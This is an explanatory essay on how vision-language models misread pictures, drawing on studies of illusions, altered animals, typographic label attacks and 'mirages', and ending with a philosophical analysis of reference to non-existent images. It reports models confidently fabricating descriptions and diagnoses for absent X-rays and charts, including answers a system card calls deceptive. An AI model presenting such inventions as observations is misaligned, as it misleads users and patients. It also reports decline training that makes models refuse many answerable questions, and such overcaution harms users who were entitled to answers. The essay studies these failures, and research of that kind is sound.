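The checker-shadow illusion depends on the same difference. In a picture of a chequerboard partly in shadow, a light square inside the shadow is the same grey as a dark square outside it. Someone who says the square in the shadow is lighter is wrong about the greys in the picture but right about the board it shows. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, is simpler because the lines don't depict an obvious scene.

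These figures are famous, so a model might answer from what it has learned about them. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this with pictures that resemble well-known illusions but contain no trick. One had Müller-Lyer arrows whose lines really differed greatly in length, and another replaced the ambiguous duck-rabbit with an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". These answers followed general knowledge about illusions and were wrong about both the surface and the scene.

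Newer models do better when the question is clear. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions, with extra reasoning ("thinking") on and off. Each illusion had a version that should reverse or otherwise change the effect, and a control version that should remove it.

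When asked "Which line is actually longer?" or a similar question, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 percent of the time. Haiku did so 3 percent of the time with thinking and 13 percent without. These answers mostly matched the lines as drawn on the surface. When asked "Which line looks longer?", the models gave illusory answers again, even if the prompt had just stated that the lines were equal. Among the answers that then named a side, Sonnet with thinking chose the illusory side 85 percent of the time. These comparisons used drawings in both directions, so always answering "top" would have matched the illusion only 50 percent of the time. Haiku without thinking scored close to that, at 55 percent.

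"Looks longer" describes how a figure appears to people, rather than the surface or a depicted scene, so "the top line looks longer" can be true of two equal lines. Watanabe's data don't show whether the models process the drawings somewhat as people do or have learned how people describe such figures.

For five of the illusions, recognition seems to explain at least some models' answers. The Kanizsa triangle consists of three discs with wedges cut out, placed so that people see a triangle between them. In Watanabe's control version, the wedges face outwards and the triangle disappears, but the models still reported one 90 to 100 percent of the time. Sonnet reported a triangle more often in the control drawings than in the real illusion.

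### Pumas with five legs

The strongest evidence that general knowledge can override a picture comes from altered pictures of familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time on pictures such as a puma with five legs and an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered ones, they were right 17 percent of the time on average, and only 2 percent when counting animals' legs. About 76 percent of their answers gave the usual fact, such as four legs for a puma.

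The models were asked "How many legs does this animal have?", so their answer, "four", seems to be a false description of the scene, even though it is right for pumas in general. General knowledge seems to have helped produce the answer, but that doesn't change what the answer is about. Similarly, if a commuter says that today's train leaves at 8:10 because it always does, the claim is still about today's train, and it is false if the company has changed the timetable.

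A more charitable interpretation is that the models were answering about the world. A picture of a five-legged puma is probably an edited picture of a four-legged one, so "four" would be a sensible guess about the animal in front of the camera. (Vo and colleagues' animals came from an image generator, but a model might not know this.)

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) makes this interpretation less plausible. The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures to 49.5 percent on the altered ones, and the models gave the usual number in 77 percent of their errors. People got 97.5 percent of the altered pictures right. The researchers then warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to "Count only what you actually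 see". This instruction clearly asks about the scene, so models that had been answering about the real animal should have improved a lot, but average accuracy rose only to 53.8 percent.

Models seem to give the usual number partly because they recognise a familiar subject in the picture, not because of how the question is worded. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to count raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed the backgrounds, which raised accuracy from 17 to 38 percent.

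The models may also have the right information and not use it. Vo and colleagues' probes of vision encoders were 95 percent accurate on the leg-counting task, so an internal state could track how many legs the picture shows while the model's answer follows the usual number for the animal. Training can reduce the problem. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two Qwen2.5-VL models went from 0 percent on the altered animals to between 22 and 35 percent after training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals.

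Some later models also do much better on these pictures without such practice. Lan and colleagues report that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3 percent on Vo and colleagues' benchmark, where the best of the original five models had scored about 20 percent. They also built a harder set using only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed in screening. Six models from 2026 scored between 17.8 and 31.3 percent on it. Models therefore still make such mistakes, but because the questions were selected this way, the scores don't measure how often they make them with ordinary pictures.

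For one part of the harder set, Lan and colleagues compared edited photographs with edited generated pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash counted correctly in 6 of 20 photographs and 26 of 100 generated pictures. The sample of photographs is small, but the results fit the idea that a model handles both kinds of picture in much the same way, even though only the photographs have a causal link to a real object.

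### Labels that override the object

A written label can also lead a model to give a wrong answer. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an object by a handwritten label attached to it, which they called "reading first, looking later". *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which recounts this finding, also reports a later test, SCAM, in which misleading writing reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average.

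Suppose a photograph shows a dog wearing a sign that reads "cat". The scene contains a dog and a sign, and the photograph's surface includes the letters of the word. Neither contains a cat, so a model that reports one is following the meaning of the writing. If somebody had instead typed "cat" across the finished photograph, the word would be on the surface but not in the scene. According to *QuISE* (2026), SCAM includes both writing that was physically present in the scene and writing that researchers added afterwards.

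For a picture of a dog with the word "cat" written on it, a test that offers only "dog" and "cat" as answers can't show whether a model distinguishes the object from the writing. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) describes a better set of options for CLIP, which would include "an image of a dog with a word cat written on top of it". A model that chooses this option has distinguished the object from the writing.

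Following a label isn't always a mistake, however. If a photograph shows a closed tin labeled "dog biscuits", it doesn't show any biscuits, but the label is good evidence of what was inside. A model that answers "dog biscuits" goes beyond what the picture shows and may well be right about the world. If an image generator made the picture, there was no real tin whose contents the answer could correctly describe.

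## What happens when models describe objects or images that are not there

A model that reports a cat because a dog in the picture is wearing a sign that reads "cat" has misdescribed a picture it received. Models also describe pictures that nobody sent them. The two failures can produce exactly the same sentence, so telling them apart depends on knowing what the model received.

| What the model received | What the picture shows | The report is |
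|---|---|---|
| a photograph of a cat | a cat | an object hallucination |
| a black rectangle or random noise | nothing recognisable | an object hallucination |
| pixels optimised to excite a "dog" state | a dog, if people can see one in it | correct, or an object hallucination |
| no picture | – | a mirage |

To make an optimised picture, researchers start with random pixel values $x$ and calculate how much each one affects the activation $s(x)$ of a chosen state. They change all the values slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat:

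$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x s(x)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Unlike steering, this changes only the input and leaves the network's computation alone. The result sometimes contains ears and muzzles that people can see too, and then a report of a dog may be right about what the picture shows. If people see only static, the report is an object hallucination, even though the state is responding much as it does to a photograph of a dog.

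### Objects that the picture doesn't show

Researchers measured object hallucination years before anyone measured mirages. CHAIR, from 2018, calculates the percentage of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image. A caption that lists a dog, a sofa, a lamp and a rug scores 25 percent if only the rug is missing. POPE, from 2023, tests models with questions such as "Is there a rug in the image?" and counts how often they answer yes about absent objects.

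Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They took questions from ten collections, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, and asked each question about the right picture, a wrong picture of the same kind, a wrong picture of a different kind, and a black rectangle. An AI judge assessed each response using a caption of the picture the model had received. A response failed if it neither pointed out the problem nor described what a wrong picture showed.

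Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 24 percent of the wrong pictures of a different kind, 38 percent of the wrong pictures of the same kind, and 74 percent of the black rectangles. Larger versions failed less often. Over all three conditions, the failure rate fell from 45 percent with 7 billion parameters to 39 percent with 32 billion and 28 percent with 72 billion.

Ahmed and colleagues call all of these failures mirages, but they are closer to object hallucinations, because a model that receives the wrong picture has still received a picture. The rates are probably too high, because human annotators disagreed with about four in ten of the failures that the judge flagged. The questions also presuppose that what they mention is present. A model that invents a fracture when asked where the fracture is might not mention one if asked to "Describe this image".

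### Two hundred questions without pictures

The term "mirage" comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 200 questions that assume a picture, such as "Identify the bird species in this photograph", without including one. The questions covered 20 categories, including brain scans, licence plates and satellite views, with ten questions in each. The models were 2025 versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. With no further instructions, they answered as if they had a picture more than 60 percent of the time on average.

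Many of the answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with matching anatomical detail. Three models named three different objects in the same non-existent astronomical photograph: Saturn with its rings, Mars with a polar ice cap, and the Moon.

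The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each response said the image was missing or expressed any uncertainty. They counted every response that did neither as a mirage. The 60 percent figure therefore measures how often models gave no warning, and a one-word answer counts as much as a full radiology report.

Instructions that developers often use to improve performance made the problem worse. When Asadi and colleagues added "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The companies' chat apps detected missing pictures more often than the same models did when the researchers accessed them directly, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the request seemed to remove this advantage. Apparently, a few words that imply a picture can lead a model to respond as if it had one, even when it receives no visual tokens.

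Gemini 3 Pro also tended to report disease when asked about medical images that did not exist. Asadi and colleagues asked it about five kinds of non-existent image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common results, as were responses without a diagnosis, but diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas came up often. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have made the model more likely to name a disease, though a patient whose photo had failed to upload might ask for the same thing.

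### Right answers without the picture

Some mirages lead to correct answers. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the pictures, and calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}} \times 100\%$$

On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with medical benchmarks generally at the upper end.

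These scores are easy to misread because a model would retain some accuracy by luck. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 got 76 percent right with pictures and 48 percent (829 of 1,730) without them, for a score of 63. Random guessing among four options would get 25 percent right, for a score of 33. GPT-5.1 did much better than that, so it was getting information from the wording of the questions, from general knowledge, or from benchmark questions that had leaked into its training data.

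Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in 23 of 30 subjects when it wasn't told, worse in five, and equally well in two. They suggest that a model works differently when it answers as though an image exists, using cues in the question that it doesn't use when guessing. They may be right, but they tested only one model this way. The added instruction also asked it to write out the reason for its choice, so telling it about the missing image was not the only difference between the two prompts.

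In one study's most extreme case, researchers took a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote explanations that mentioned visual findings, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A detailed description of an X-ray therefore doesn't show that a model used the image.

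One remedy is to delete every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the picture. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, below the roughly 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. All three models had answered these remaining questions wrongly from the text alone, so 15.4 percent probably understates how well GPT-5.1 can interpret microscope images.

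Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images or that all high benchmark scores are invalid. They say they haven't identified the internal mechanism behind mirages. Their paper was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

### Rates that depend on the test

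The models in that study date from late 2025 or earlier, and the rate has not fallen with every new release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. The earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content missing and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

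Four months later the problem was back. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 failed the same kind of test about 34 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 failed 89 percent of the time when the prompt set strict output rules, such as giving only an integer, and 54 percent under looser rules. OpenAI partly blames the strict rules, since a model that may write only an integer can't mention that a chart is missing. They can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under the looser rules.

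Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested newer models in June 2026 on about 19,000 pairs of questions and pictures. As in the later study by Ahmed and colleagues, a quarter of the pictures were right, half were wrong and a quarter were black. (The paper labels the black ones "Blank/Noise", but none contain noise.) The paper reports failures as a share of all pairs, including those with the right picture, so the worst possible score is 75 percent. The table converts three models' scores into shares of the wrong and black pictures only. The second column shows the results when the prompt also told the model to classify the picture as related to the question, unrelated or blank.

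| Model | Gave no sign of uncertainty | Classified the picture as related |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

The first column overstates the problem, because an accurate description of a wrong picture also counts as a failure if it expresses no uncertainty. The gap between the columns is still large. These models can usually identify an unsuitable picture when asked whether it is suitable, but they seldom point it out otherwise. Some weaker models, however, such as Gemma 3 4B, classified most of the unsuitable pictures as related.

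In a test by Miah and colleagues, variation among a model's answers was a weak sign that it was inventing them. They sampled Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers repeatedly and measured how much the meanings varied. This measure separated suitable from unsuitable pictures with a score of only 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that ignored the answers scored 0.88. It combined a simple check for blank pictures with a measure of how closely parts of the picture matched the question in CLIP's internal vectors.

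### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model that can answer without a picture may sometimes ignore one it is given. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 32 billion.

They first had to decide which responses to count. They ran each question with and without its picture and labelled the response with the picture as follows:

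- *Mirage-like*: the two responses gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
- *Non-mirage-like*: without the picture, the model said that it couldn't answer or was uncertain because it had no image.
- *Ambiguous*: the model answered confidently both times, but the answers or the wording differed. They left these responses out.

The labels are approximate, because a response still counts as mirage-like if the model uses an X-ray to identify pneumonia but would have guessed pneumonia without the image.

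A probe trained on these labels might learn only which topics lead to mirages. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. The rewording sometimes changed the label, which let them pair a mirage-like response with a non-mirage-like one to nearly the same question about the same picture. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses. The table gives accuracies in percent, where chance is 50, for probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer.

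| Model and method | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5, linear probe | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5, words only | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, linear probe | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, words only | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

The probes beat the word classifier every time, though by only 1.3 points for Ovis2.5 on MedXpertQA. A different probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the picture, did much better, scoring up to 97 percent on VQA-RAD. But the labels also came from comparing the model's responses with and without the picture, so this probe may partly be detecting that one response was a refusal.

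Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the vision encoder or the projector. In the usual design, the encoder processes the picture before the model combines it with the question, so two questions about the same picture produce the same encoder activations, and no probe could separate a matched pair at that stage. The difference between the two responses must arise later, in the language model.

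### One kind of mirage or two?

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model ignores visual information and answers from the text. In the other, it builds false visual content in its activations and answers from that, as if it had been given a picture of a dog, for example.

Their evidence is indirect. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where short questions such as "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" give little away. An AI annotator judged that a person would need the picture for 98 percent of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages, compared with 58 percent for MMMU-Pro and 50 percent for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much a question's text helps a model find the correct answer $a^*$, compared with an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?":

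$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_{\emptyset})$$

For Ovis2.5, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the correct answer less likely. The proposed explanation is that a model helped so little by the text must be using something else, and that mixing two mechanisms would make the probes less accurate on the other two benchmarks.

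One of the paper's own checks doesn't fit very well with its split between two kinds of mirage. If the two kinds were interfering with each other, training probes only on questions that need the picture, or only on those that don't, should have raised accuracy, but it stayed between 58 and 61 percent. The paper suggests that what a person needs a picture for may differ from what a model needs it for, which is reasonable but leaves the split without direct support.

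The paper's abstract presents the two kinds as a finding, but its limitations section calls them a hypothesis. Nobody has yet tested it causally. One test would be to take a model that describes a dog when given no picture, look for its usual visual "dog" direction before the word "dog" appears, and remove that direction. If the model had built false visual content, the dog in its description should disappear or change. If it was answering from the text, the removal should make little difference.

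### What ordinary training permits

Ahmed and colleagues argue that mirages follow from the way models are trained. Training on questions uses the same kind of loss as training on captions, with the answer in place of the caption. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$, over pictures $V$, questions $Q$ and answers $A$. The researchers measure how much the model uses pictures by comparing its answers for $V$ with its answers for another picture $V'$ that could have come with the same question:

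$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid Q, V)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid Q, V')\big)\right]$$

KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical, so $G$ is zero if changing the picture never changes the answer. A *mirage solution* is a model with $G(\theta) = 0$ whose loss is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible.

Their first proposition says how much a model loses by ignoring pictures. If $\theta^*$ is the best model and $\theta_{\text{text}}$ the best one that ignores them, then

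$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{text}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose every training question is "What animal is on the sofa?", the picture always shows the answer, and 90 percent of the answers are "dog" and the rest "cat". Ignoring the pictures then raises the average loss per question by about 0.33. If 99 percent of the answers are "dog", the increase is only 0.06, and a model can come close to the lowest possible loss without using the pictures.

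The proposition shows that training can produce such models, but not that it does. It also applies much better to some requests than to others. The request "Describe this image" gives almost no information about the caption, so a model that ignored the picture would have a very high loss. In the researchers' ten collections, having the picture raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points.

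The second proposition concerns inputs that training leaves out. If every training question comes with the right picture, the loss doesn't depend on what the model does when there is none. Ahmed and colleagues then assume that the model fills the gap by averaging over the pictures $v$ that usually go with the question:

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, \text{no picture}) = \sum_{v} \hat{p}(v \mid q)\; p_\theta(a \mid q, v)$$

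where $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is how likely picture $v$ is to go with question $q$.

This would explain the alarming diagnoses, since people tend to publish medical images that show something wrong.

However, the formula describes only the model's answers, not whether the model represents a picture. If $\hat{p}$ matches the training data and the model has learned to answer correctly from pictures, the sum is $p(a \mid q)$, the probability of the answer given the question. The best model that ignores pictures would give each answer with the same probability. Counting answers therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of mirage that Ben-Levi and colleagues propose, one in which the model represents a likely picture and one in which it answers directly from the text.

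### Training models to decline

The first of the remedy's two stages contrasts the right picture with wrong ones. In the theoretical version, each picture is scored by how much more likely it makes the correct answer than no picture would, and the loss is low if the right picture scores highest. A model that ignores pictures gives all $K$ of them the same score, so its loss is always $\log K$, or about 1.61 for five pictures. Ahmed and colleagues prove that no mirage solution minimises this loss combined with the ordinary one if pictures carry some information about the answers.

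The theorem proves less than it might appear to. Under the same condition, the first proposition already implies that a mirage solution doesn't quite minimise the ordinary loss. The theorem also caps what a model can gain on the contrast at $I(A;V \mid Q)$, which was already too small. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues used a different contrast, which compares pictures with questions without using the answers. When they trained with the theorem's version as a check, the failure rate hardly changed.

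In the second stage, which is more straightforward, the model is given each training question four times, once with the right picture, once with a black one and twice with wrong ones, and learns to answer only when the picture is right. Across ten models, some of them trained more than once, the two stages together reduced failure rates from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. Afterward, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on only 0.4 percent of black pictures, but still on 24 percent of wrong pictures of the same kind as the right one, where it has to detect, for instance, that an X-ray doesn't show what the question asks about.

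Further experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B support the idea that the missing training cases matter. Fine-tuning the model only on questions with the right pictures raised its failure rate from 45 to 96 percent. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right pictures resulted in a rate of 77 percent. Training it with wrong pictures resulted in a rate of 6 percent, whether the pictures were chosen at random or carefully matched.

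The training also makes models decline questions they could have answered. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined to answer for 3 percent of the right pictures before training and 15 percent afterwards, averaged over four training runs. One run of InternVL3-8B brought failures down to 3 percent, but the model declined to answer for 44 percent of the right pictures. The training did not improve accuracy on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, so learning when to decline doesn't seem to make a model better at reading the pictures it accepts.

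Ahmed and colleagues trained and tested their models with black pictures rather than with no picture. These inputs differ because a black picture still produces visual tokens, while a missing one produces none. A model could therefore learn to decline whenever it gets a black picture and still describe a dog when the user forgets to attach a picture.

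## What a description is about when its object does not exist

Suppose a tester asks a vision-language model "What does this X-ray show?" and attaches nothing, because there is no X-ray. The model replies, "The X-ray shows a fracture of the left wrist." The words "fracture" and "wrist" have their ordinary reference, but it is unclear what "the X-ray" contributes. Three claims about the reply all look plausible:

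- The model has written something true or false.
- Whether it is true depends on what the thing that "the X-ray" stands for is like.
- "The X-ray" stands for nothing.

These claims can't all be true, because something that doesn't exist can't show a fracture or fail to show one. Philosophers have argued about the same problem for over a century, mostly using the example of "the present King of France", and the best-known solutions differ in which claim they reject.

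### False, or neither true nor false?

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, gives up the claim that the sentence depends on what "the X-ray" stands for. On his theory of descriptions, the sentence means only that there is exactly one X-ray (in this context, one that the user supplied) and that it shows a fracture. There is no such X-ray, so the model has made a false statement about what exists. Russell later insisted, in *Mr Strawson on referring*, that he had never meant his theory as an analysis of speakers' states of mind. The theory is therefore easy to apply to a model, because it does not depend on the model's intentions, if it has any.

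The theory is less comfortable with negative findings. Let $F$ be "is an X-ray that the user supplied" and $G$ be "shows an abnormality". "The X-ray does not show an abnormality" can then mean either of these:

$$\exists x\,(Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \to y = x) \land \neg Gx)$$

$$\neg\exists x\,(Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \to y = x) \land Gx)$$

The upper formula is false because it requires an X-ray. The lower one is true because it only denies that there is an X-ray with an abnormality. Russell used this distinction to explain how "The present King of France is not bald" can be true when France has no king. In a test by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray that nobody had supplied and concluded "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected". This conclusion was true if read as the lower formula, since nobody had detected anything, but it would give a patient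 unfounded reassurance.

P. F. Strawson held that someone who says "The King of France is wise" presupposes, rather than asserts, that there is a king. If there is no king, then, as Cohen (2008) explains the view, the speaker hasn't attributed wisdom to anyone, even falsely. The model's sentence would likewise be meaningful, but the model wouldn't have used it to say anything true or false about an X-ray. Its error came earlier, when it responded as if there were an X-ray. This fits how people would correct it, by saying "I didn't attach an X-ray" rather than "No, it doesn't show a fracture".

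Russell thought that calling such sentences "false" was "purely a verbal question". Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, partly agrees but doesn't find the remark very helpful. For models, misreading an X-ray differs in practice from wrongly assuming that one exists, since a model can learn to decline unsuitable pictures without getting better at reading suitable ones. But a follower of Russell can also mark this difference by asking which part of the analysis is false. The existence part is false if there is no X-ray, and the part about the fracture is false if the X-ray shows a healthy wrist.

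Relying on intuitions about which sentences are false would also be unwise. *Is There a Uniform Explanation for Strawsonian Contrast Cases?* discusses a pair of examples that were a problem for Strawson's original view. "The king of France is bald" seems neither true nor false, but "New Zealand was visited yesterday by the king of France" seems plainly false. One difference is that the first sentence describes the king, whereas the second describes what happened in New Zealand. By this standard, "The X-ray shows a fracture of your wrist" would be neither true nor false, while "Your wrist has a fracture that is visible on the X-ray" would be false, even though the model has surely gone wrong in the same way in both.

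### When "that" still picks something out

If a model writes "That is a dog" when the user has supplied no picture, "that" refers to nothing. If the user has supplied a photograph of a cat, the same sentence is a different mistake, because "that" refers to the cat and the model has said something false about it.

*Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) describes several situations between complete success and complete failure. In them, a speaker thinks he sees a man in the distance and asks, "Is the man carrying a walking stick the professor of history?" The table adds a counterpart for a model that writes "That X-ray shows a fracture".

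| What the speaker saw | What the user attached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a man with a walking stick | an X-ray | the phrase refers and the description fits |
| a man with an umbrella | an MRI scan | the phrase refers although the description doesn't fit |
| a rock | a holiday photograph | the phrase refers, but to something of the wrong sort |
| nothing (a trick of the light) | nothing | the phrase doesn't refer |

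Donnellan thinks reference fails only if there is nothing one could point to and say "That is what he was referring to". His speaker has something in mind, and for the model, the uploaded image has to fill that role. On Kaplan's stricter view, "that" could refer to the holiday photograph, but "that X-ray" could not. A black rectangle belongs in the same row as the rock, because "That image is black" would be true of it.

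Asadi and colleagues similarly distinguish hallucinations from mirages. A hallucinating model adds made-up details within a valid "epistemic frame", such as an image the user supplied, whereas a mirage involves a false frame. Parts of a mirage can still refer to real things. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro which art movement a non-existent painting belonged to, it identified the painting as Giotto's *Entry into Jerusalem*, from about 1305. Giotto's name still refers to Giotto, and some of what the model wrote about his style may well have been true. The model went wrong in writing "This is a fresco by Giotto", because there was no painting for "this" to refer to.

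### An X-ray that doesn't exist

The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong would have denied that "the X-ray" stands for nothing. As Russell presents his view, every grammatically correct description stands for an object, even if the object doesn't exist. The model's sentence would then be about a non-existent X-ray, and it would be true, because Meinong held that such objects have the properties we describe them as having. For example, he counted "The round square is round" as true, while Russell counted it as false. A model could therefore hardly misdescribe a non-existent X-ray, so its error would be to present the X-ray as real.

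Russell's main objection was that these objects lead to contradictions. "The existent present King of France", for instance, would have to both exist and not exist. Mirages raise a more everyday version of the problem. If a model writes "The X-ray you attached shows a fracture", it has described an X-ray that the user attached, although the user attached nothing.

Logic Museum's *Russell on Denoting* defends Meinong by pointing out that he did not attribute existence or any other kind of being to non-existent objects. This fairly answers the accusation that he believed in a realm of half-real things. But a follower of Meinong still needs a rule for which properties a non-existent object gets from its description, and that rule should exclude the property of being attached to a message.

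Asadi and colleagues' definition of "mirage" as the "non-real image imagined by the model" sounds a little like Meinong, and they write of models seeing mirages. If there really were such images, we could ask whether GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported different tissues on a non-existent slide, disagreed about one slide or correctly described two. No fact about slides could settle this. It is safer to treat "the model saw a mirage" as a colourful way of saying that the model described an image when there wasn't one.

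### A fiction that nobody announced

A medical teacher can write "The X-ray shows a fracture of the left wrist" at the top of an exam question without making a mistake, even if there is no X-ray. The students treat the sentence as true for the purposes of the exercise. Pretence theories explain talk about things that don't exist in a similar way. The sentence is true within a pretence, just as "Sherlock Holmes is a detective" is true within the stories. Strawson seems to have allowed for something similar. Donnellan notes a footnote in which Strawson suggests that a description that fits nothing may still refer in a "secondary" way, perhaps as we refer to make-believe things.

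On this view, the model's sentence is true in a story that the model is making up, so the model can hardly get the fracture wrong unless it contradicts itself. Its mistake is failing to tell the user that this is a story. This fits quite well with how Asadi and colleagues count mirages, since they exclude responses in which the model acknowledges that it is describing a hypothetical case.

However, pretending that there is an X-ray is different from wrongly assuming there is one. A person who pretends normally knows how things really are, and it is doubtful that a model producing a mirage does. A defender could reply that a text can work as fiction even if its author wasn't pretending. People can enjoy an old traveller's tale as a story even if the traveller believed every word. But then whether the text is fiction depends on how readers take it, and a patient who trusts the model's report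 isn't reading it as fiction. The pretence theory works well when a user asks for an invented radiology report, but much less well for a mirage.

### What the model described

Each of these answers concerns the truth of the sentence. We also say that the model *described an X-ray*, and this seems true although there was no X-ray. Franz Brentano raised the general problem in 1874. He held that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object. In judgement we affirm or deny something, and in desire we desire something. He called this "intentional inexistence", where the "in" is usually taken to mean that the object exists *in* the mental state, not that it fails to exist. The problem is that people can think about or desire things that exist nowhere else. If thinking about something is a relation to it, it is unclear what they are related to in these cases.

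Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, approaches the problem through the grammar of verbs. Nobody can bite Zeus, because biting requires something real to bite. But "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is true. Verbs like "worship" and "think of" take what she calls intentional objects, which have three connected features:

- The object may not exist.
- It may be indeterminate. You can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but you can't hit a man who has no particular height.
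- Not every true description of it will do. People who worship the sun needn't accept that they worship a mass of hot matter.

"Describe", like "worship", can take an object that does not exist, so "The model described an X-ray" can be true when there is no X-ray. "The model examined an X-ray" cannot, because "examine", like "bite", requires a real object. A real fracture runs through a particular bone at a particular angle, but the fracture in the model's description need not have any particular angle. If the user asks about the angle, the model may make one up.

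Anscombe thinks it is a mistake to ask what sort of thing an intentional object is, and compares this to asking about a direct object in grammar. Take the made-up sentence "John sent Mary a book". If someone asks what John sent, according to the sentence, the answer is "a book", but there is no answer to which book. The direct object, in her old-fashioned sense of the term, is neither the words "a book", because John isn't supposed to have sent Mary some words, nor any actual book. We understand the question and its answer without finding a further entity for the answer to name. *Sensation and the Grammar of Life* (2021) accordingly calls her enquiry grammatical rather than ontological.

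The same goes for the model. If asked what it described, we can say that it described an X-ray of a fractured wrist. This answer gives the intentional object without committing us to Meinong's non-existent X-ray or to a picture inside the model. Researchers might one day find that some mirages involve false visual content in a model's activations, but that would be a discovery about how the model produced the description, not what it described. Similarly, the Greeks worshipped Zeus, even though they presumably also had an idea of him.

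Anscombe also distinguishes intentional objects from what she calls material objects. A man aims at what he takes for a stag, but it is his father. The stag is the intentional object of his aim. His father is the material object, because the dark patch in the leaves that the man is aiming at is his father's hat. If the man were hallucinating the whole scene, his father wouldn't be the material object, even if the shot happened to hit his father.

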